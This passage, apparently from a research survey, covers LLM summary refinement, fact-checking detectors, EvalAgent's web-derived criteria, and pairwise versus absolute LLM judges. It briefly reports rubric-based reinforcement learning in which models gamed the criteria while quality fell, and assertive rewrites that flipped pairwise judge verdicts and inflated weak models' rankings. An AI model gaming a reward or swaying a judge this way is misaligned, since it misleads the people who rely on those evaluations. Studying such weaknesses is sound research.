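*MAMM-Refine* (Wan, Chen and colleagues, 2025) provides the most direct test of DCR's division of labour on stronger models, using GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The table shows the average MiniCheck score, out of 100, for summaries from three datasets. GPT-4o did every step, except in the third row, where Claude did the detection.

| Steps | MediaSum | MeetingBank | UltraChat |
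|---|---|---|---|
| None (original summaries) | 74.4 | 82.1 | 77.6 |
| Edit | 77.6 | 76.9 | 75.8 |
| Detect, edit | 77.4 | 81.9 | 78.3 |
| Critique, edit | 78.9 | 85.1 | 80.0 |
| Detect, critique, edit | 79.2 | 86.6 | 80.5 |

Editing without a critique made the summaries worse on two of the three datasets. Adding a critique helped on all three, and also adding a detector brought only another 0.3 to 1.5 points. GPT-4o's own ratings of the summaries were slightly lower with the detector on MediaSum and UltraChat and slightly higher on MeetingBank. The original DCR experiments used MiniCheck as the detector, but these used a different one, so the MiniCheck score is a fairer measure here.

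Writing the critique as a separate step also helped. A detector that reasons before giving its verdict already produces a kind of explanation, but GPT-4o's explanations from that step matched the error people described in only 54% of cases. With a separate critique step and a detector that combined both models, the figure was 67%. When Wan and colleagues gave GPT-4o the sentences people had marked wrong, the figure rose to 95%, so almost all the remaining failures came from failing to detect that a sentence was wrong.

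For models of this strength, a separate critique is still worth having, but a separate detector is optional. These models are well behind those of late 2026, which may be able to check, explain and edit in a single pass. Newer models still make the errors DCR was designed to fix. Hobbs and Hinson (2026), in *GauntletScore*, cite an October 2026 leaderboard that measures how often models add unsupported claims when summarising documents. The rate was between 6.5% and 19.2% for the latest models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI.

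### Fact-checkers since MiniCheck

Better detectors would allow DCR to correct more errors, but detectors have improved slowly on the data used to test DCR. Researchers compare fact-checkers on LLM-AggreFact, a benchmark that Tang and colleagues introduced with MiniCheck and that includes the human-labeled MediaSum sentences. The usual measure is balanced accuracy, which averages the share of supported claims that a checker accepts and the share of unsupported claims that it catches, so guessing scores 50%.

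The version of MiniCheck used in DCR had a balanced accuracy of 73.6% on the MediaSum sentences. A later version with 7 billion parameters reached 76.0%, according to figures in *HalluGuard* (2025). In November 2026, the seven leading systems that Hobbs and Hinson list scored lower than this later version on MediaSum, between 72.4% and 75.3%, but had slightly higher averages over all eleven datasets.

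Hobbs and Hinson sell the system with the highest average, GauntletScore, which combines verdicts from three models. On MediaSum it caught 58% of the unsupported sentences, fewer than the 64% that MiniCheck caught in DCR. But it wrongly rejected only about 9% of the supported sentences, compared with roughly 17% for MiniCheck. In DCR, it would therefore leave more errors uncorrected but send fewer supported sentences for editing.

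The labels may be part of the difficulty. Wadhwa and colleagues point out that people can disagree about whether a document supports a claim, and no checker can match labels that careful readers would dispute. In *InFi-Check*, Bai, Si and colleagues (2026) trained a checker to identify the type of error instead of giving only a yes-or-no verdict. The detector then does part of the critic's work, and readers can check the error type when the verdict is in doubt.

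## Choosing the criteria and the form of judgment

DCR depends on a clear standard of correctness. Someone who asks for a speech or a short story has no such standard and may not be able to list everything that would make it good. Wadhwa and Durrett co-wrote two papers in 2025 that bear on judging this kind of text. The first, on a system called EvalAgent, is about which criteria a judge should use, and the second is about whether a judge should score each response separately or choose between two.

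### Finding criteria on the web

In *EVALAGENT*, Wadhwa, Sprague and colleagues (2025) distinguish explicit from implicit criteria with the example of a person who asks for help drafting an academic talk on coffee intake and research productivity. An explicit criterion follows directly from the request, for example that the response should be an academic talk. An implicit criterion is one that a good response should meet even though the user didn't state it, such as focusing on big-picture questions. A novice may not know to ask for this, and an experienced speaker may think it too obvious to mention.

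EvalAgent looks for implicit criteria in advice that people have published online. GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024, does everything except the search itself:

1. It writes three search queries about the kind of text, such as "what are the key components of an academic talk". Searching for the request itself could return pages about coffee.
2. Google returns 30 pages for each query. The model rates each page for expertise and for relevance to the request, and keeps the best five. For the academic talk, it kept university pages, faculty blogs and advice from Reddit.
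3. The model answers the query from each page and merges the answers into one list, with an instruction to delete nothing.
4. It combines the lists from the three queries and rewrites each piece of advice as a yes-or-no criterion beginning "the response should". It then drops any that can't apply, such as advice about revising after feedback.
5. It rates each criterion's relevance to the request from 0 to 10 and sorts the list.

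The pages that EvalAgent kept averaged 3.77 out of 5 for expertise, between "fair" and "good" on the scale in its instructions, so some of the "expert" advice is fairly ordinary.

### Asking people who wanted the answer

Wadhwa and colleagues tested EvalAgent on about 2,000 writing requests from nine datasets. In most of them, the criteria came from someone other than the person who made the request. The team therefore collected Ask-then-Critique, a set of 310 instructions whose authors also wrote critiques of the responses.

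Students in a graduate course on language processing each wrote two requests that might be useful to them, gave each one to two chatbots, and commented on at least three aspects of every response. One student wanted a short podcast on why sleep matters, for listeners who rarely get enough, and thought the response should show empathy for their struggles. Wadhwa and colleagues rewrote comments like this as criteria.

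These students knew what they had wanted, while paid annotators usually have to guess. But they wrote the comments as coursework. The assignment suggested aspects to consider, such as structure and flow, and required students to point out a flaw in at least two of the four responses, so they might not have made some of these complaints otherwise.

### Less obvious, but also less useful

Three annotators rated about 700 criteria for 54 of the requests. They marked each criterion as obvious or not, and rated its usefulness for judging a response on a scale from 1 to 3, where 2 meant "nice to have" and 3 meant essential.

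| Source of the criteria | Criteria per request | Share rated obvious | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| The request, split into parts | 6 | 0.96 | 2.94 |
| Model asked for 30 criteria | 30 | 0.78 | 2.67 |
| People | 9 | 0.73 | 2.69 |
| EvalAgent, web only | 22 | 0.58 | 2.46 |

The web criteria were less obvious than the model-written ones, as intended, but the annotators also found them less useful. Some trade-off is natural, since the requirements stated in the request are both obvious and essential. But a criterion can be useful without being obvious, because the criteria from people were slightly less obvious than the model's and just as useful.

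The annotators often disagreed about the web criteria. Fleiss' kappa was about 0.25 for both questions, lower than for the completeness labels in INQUISITIVE-BROAD. None of the three annotators was hired as a specialist in the tasks, and a specialist might insist on advice that they considered optional. That would strengthen the case for EvalAgent, but the study didn't test it.

Wadhwa and colleagues also measured recall, the share of human criteria that a generated list covers, on three datasets. The web criteria had a recall of 0.50, compared with 0.62 for 30 model-written criteria. Combining the two gave an average of 55 criteria and a recall of 0.74, while asking the model for 60 criteria gave only 0.69. The web search therefore found some criteria that people care about and that the model missed even when asked for a longer list.

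But the advantage is modest. It was largest on a set of 12 fiction-writing requests, where the combined list was also longer than the model's (69 criteria versus 60). On the other two datasets, including Ask-then-Critique, the methods did about equally well over the first ten criteria, so a developer who checks only ten would gain little from the search.

Recall also doesn't penalise useless criteria, and GPT-4o mini applied a loose standard for what counted as covered. One student wanted a fluid, heartfelt structure rather than a list. The model matched this to a criterion about including a personal touch, such as a memorable experience, which a list could also meet.

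### The revision test

Wadhwa and colleagues also checked whether models could act on the criteria. For about 200 requests, a model wrote a response and GPT-4o mini decided which criteria the response met. When the response failed a criterion, the first model revised it to meet that criterion and GPT-4o mini checked it again.

| Model | Criteria | Met at first | Met after revision | Failures corrected |
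|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Web | 51% | 90% | 79% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Model-written | 62% | 91% | 75% |
| GPT-4o | Web | 57% | 90% | 77% |
| GPT-4o | Model-written | 65% | 92% | 77% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Web | 47% | 86% | 74% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Model-written | 60% | 90% | 75% |

All three models improved more on the web criteria, and Wadhwa and colleagues conclude that these are the most actionable. But the web criteria also had lower pass rates at first, which left more room for improvement. Claude's rate could rise by at most 49 points on the web criteria and 38 on the model-written ones. The last column allows for this by counting only the criteria that the first response failed. On those, the results for the two kinds are nearly the same, so the web criteria were about as easy to act on as the model-written ones.

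A low starting rate has some value, because a criterion that every response meets can't distinguish good responses from bad ones. But responses can fail a criterion because it doesn't suit the task. One web criterion called for charts, which the tested models couldn't draw. The test also didn't measure whether readers preferred the revised responses, which could have gained several "nice to have" features and become worse overall.

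### Criteria in later evaluation and training

In *FinAutoRubric*, Lee, Yun and colleagues (2026) tested EvalAgent on three financial research benchmarks with rubrics written by experts. They scored eight responses to each question with the generated criteria and with the expert rubric, then compared the rankings. EvalAgent's search for advice brought no clear benefit, as its Kendall's tau was between 0.49 and 0.55, compared with 0.49 to 0.58 for a model that wrote a rubric in one call.

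EvalAgent named many of the things the experts wanted to check, but it matched only 19% to 24% of their criteria when a match also required the right value. General advice on writing a financial report might include stating a company's debt ratio, but it won't contain the ratio itself, so a judge with only that advice would accept a wrong figure. Lee and colleagues' own system researches the values and matched 41% to 81% of the criteria.

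Other researchers have used criteria as rewards, so that a model in training gets a higher reward for a response that meets more of them. *Deep Research as Rubric for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) used criteria based on outside evidence to train competitive 8-billion-parameter models on only 1,000 to 3,000 examples. *DR Tulu* (2025) also starts from search-based criteria but changes them during training, since a fixed list can't cover new behaviour in the model.

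Training on criteria can also make responses worse in ways the criteria don't cover. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) found that judges with a rubric preferred the trained model, while judges without one preferred the model from before training. The gains were mostly in completeness and in criteria about whether something is present. Factual correctness, concision, relevance and overall quality declined. Checking the criteria more accurately reduced the problem but didn't remove it.

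This is a concern for EvalAgent, because many of its criteria require a response to include something and few would penalise padding. *Rubrics on Trial* (2026) partly addresses the problem by comparing rubrics using pairs of synthetic responses and discouraging unnecessary criteria. The resulting rubrics led to better training.

### Distracted evaluation

Even with the right criterion, a judge may respond to something else. Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, call this distracted evaluation. Tuhina Tripathi led the work with Wadhwa, Durrett and Scott Niekum. Let R(y | x, p) be the judge's verdict on response y to prompt x under criterion p, and let y_f be the same response with an irrelevant feature f added. If the two versions are equally good under p, the judge is distracted when

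R(y | x, p) ≠ R(y_f | x, p).

Tripathi and colleagues tested an assertive tone, long-winded language and flattery as distractors. They compared absolute scoring, on a scale from 1 to 7, with pairwise comparison, in which the judge could also declare a tie. They showed the judges each pair in both orders and combined the results to limit any preference for the response shown first.

The controlled test used 400 requests with formatting rules that a program can check. One was to say whether the Arctic is cold most of the year, using bullet points, more than five capitalised words, and neither "yes" nor "no". GPT-4 wrote a response that followed all the rules, then a second version that contained a distractor but still followed them. The judges had instructions to consider only the formatting, so the right verdict was a tie. They gave both versions the same score in 85% to 93% of cases in absolute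 scoring, but declared a tie in only 2% to 7% in pairwise comparison.

The second test used MT-Bench, a set of 80 open-ended questions with responses from six older models. Tripathi and colleagues recorded which of two responses a judge preferred, had another model rewrite the losing one to add a distractor, and asked the judge again. The rewrite was supposed to keep the factual claims unchanged, including wrong ones. In one puzzle about passengers on a bus, a model had answered 15 instead of 38, and the assertive version called it "indisputable that 15 people boarded the bus".

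The distractors reversed about 35% of pairwise judgments and 9% of absolute ones. The gap was similar for every distractor and judge. These figures count changed verdicts rather than errors, and some rewrites may have improved the writing as well as the tone. A neutral paraphrase of each losing response would have shown how many reversals come from rewriting alone.

Developers could exploit the effect. When Tripathi and colleagues made the responses of the three lowest-ranked models more assertive, those models rose sharply in a ranking based on pairwise comparisons, while the ranking based on absolute scores changed less.

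### Whether absolute scores are just too coarse

A judge that gives two responses a 6 has ignored the distractor, but it might also give both a 6 if one were slightly better. Absolute scores would then look robust simply because they rarely change.

Tripathi and colleagues provide a partial reply. They compared responses that followed all three formatting rules with responses that broke one, two or three of them. Both forms of judgment usually identified the better response, so absolute scores were fine-grained enough to reflect a broken rule. When the worse response also had an assertive tone, pairwise judges became much less accurate, especially if it broke only one or two rules, but absolute scores stayed about as accurate.

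But many real differences are subtler than a broken rule. *PersEvalBench* (2026) tested five judges on 403 pairs of responses in which one used information about the user more appropriately. When the judges scored responses from 1 to 5, they rated the right response higher in 63.0% of pairs, tied in 35.9%, and were wrong in only about 1%. When they compared the two responses directly, they were right 89.0% of the time. Breaking the ties at random would raise the accuracy of absolute scoring to about 81%, so pairwise comparison was detecting real differences that the scores missed.

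*Spillover-Aware Multi-Value Steering for Pluralistic LLM Alignment* (2026) reports a similar pattern for small changes in which values a response emphasises. Pairwise judges preferred the changed responses 55% to 65% of the time, while scores from 0 to 10 barely changed. Scores can also cluster near the top of the scale. In *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026), the average MT-Bench score was 9.58 out of 10.

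Pairwise judges also pick winners when there may be no real difference. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), two small OpenAI models scored two sets of responses, with no significant difference between the sets. When the same models had to pick the better response, they often changed their choice when asked again. So the coarseness objection is right about subtle differences, but a pairwise verdict doesn't prove that a difference exists.

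### What newer judges do

Tripathi and colleagues tested only four judges, all open models from the Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families, none of them current. They left out GPT models, partly because those models had written or edited the test responses. They used no human judges, so a developer can't use the results to decide whether to ask people for scores or preferences.

Later work suggests that distraction depends heavily on the judge. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) measured the bias towards longer responses in 21 judges, including recent frontier models, and found almost none in pairwise comparisons on MT-Bench. *Judging the Judges* (2026) found that three judges favoured longer responses, Claude slightly favoured shorter ones and GPT-4o was close to neutral. Neither result covers an assertive or flattering tone, but a developer still shouldn't assume that a current judge would reverse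 35% of its verdicts. The developer can measure the rate by adding distractors to a sample of responses.

Absolute scoring is also prone to bias. Li, Dou and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, found that scores from even the most advanced models shifted with the order of the rubric, the score labels and the score attached to a reference answer. Training may reduce the weaknesses of both absolute and pairwise judgment. In *J1* (2025), a judge trained to give absolute scores tied on as few as 9% of pairs, while the best pairwise version still gave inconsistent verdicts on up to 20%.

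### Scales, again

Tripathi and colleagues acknowledge that raters use scales differently, citing the work on EBR. This is the main drawback of absolute scores. Pairwise comparison avoids much of this problem, because a strict rater and a lenient one can still agree on which of two responses is better.

Anand (2026), in *Ask Which, Not How Good*, measured how much this matters when LLM judges rank systems. With one judge and an unlimited number of questions, the reliability of absolute scores can rise only to

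σₛ² / (σₛ² + σₛⱼ²),

where σₛ² is the variation due to real differences between the systems and σₛⱼ² is the variation due to judges rating particular systems differently. A judge who is equally strict with every system adds nothing to the second term. For current judges scoring from 0 to 5, this ceiling was between 0.80 and 0.93 on four sets of questions. For pairwise comparison it was 0.986, although a system won 8.6 percentage points more often when the judge saw it first.

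Judges can agree closely and still be distracted, because several may like the same assertive tone. The results from Anand and from Tripathi and colleagues can therefore both be right. Pairwise comparison makes judges more consistent with one another, while absolute scoring, at least with the older judges, kept them closer to the stated criterion.

A list of yes-or-no criteria might combine some of the advantages. Each response still gets its own score, but 20 checks allow finer distinctions than one rating out of 7. Neither 2025 paper tested whether such a list resists distractors.

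The group has since divided the judgment differently for tasks with many valid answers. Wadhwa, Singha Roy and colleagues (2026) built CREATE, a benchmark of 931 questions. Each requires a model to find varied connections between, for example, a racing driver and a former partner of a named celebrity. The benchmark scores whether each connection is true, how specific it is and how much it differs from the others. Three LLM judges agreed far more on scores built from these parts than on direct ratings of creativity (Krippendorff's alpha, another measure of agreement beyond chance, was 0.76 against 0.31). The combined score correlated moderately with human ratings, at 0.55.
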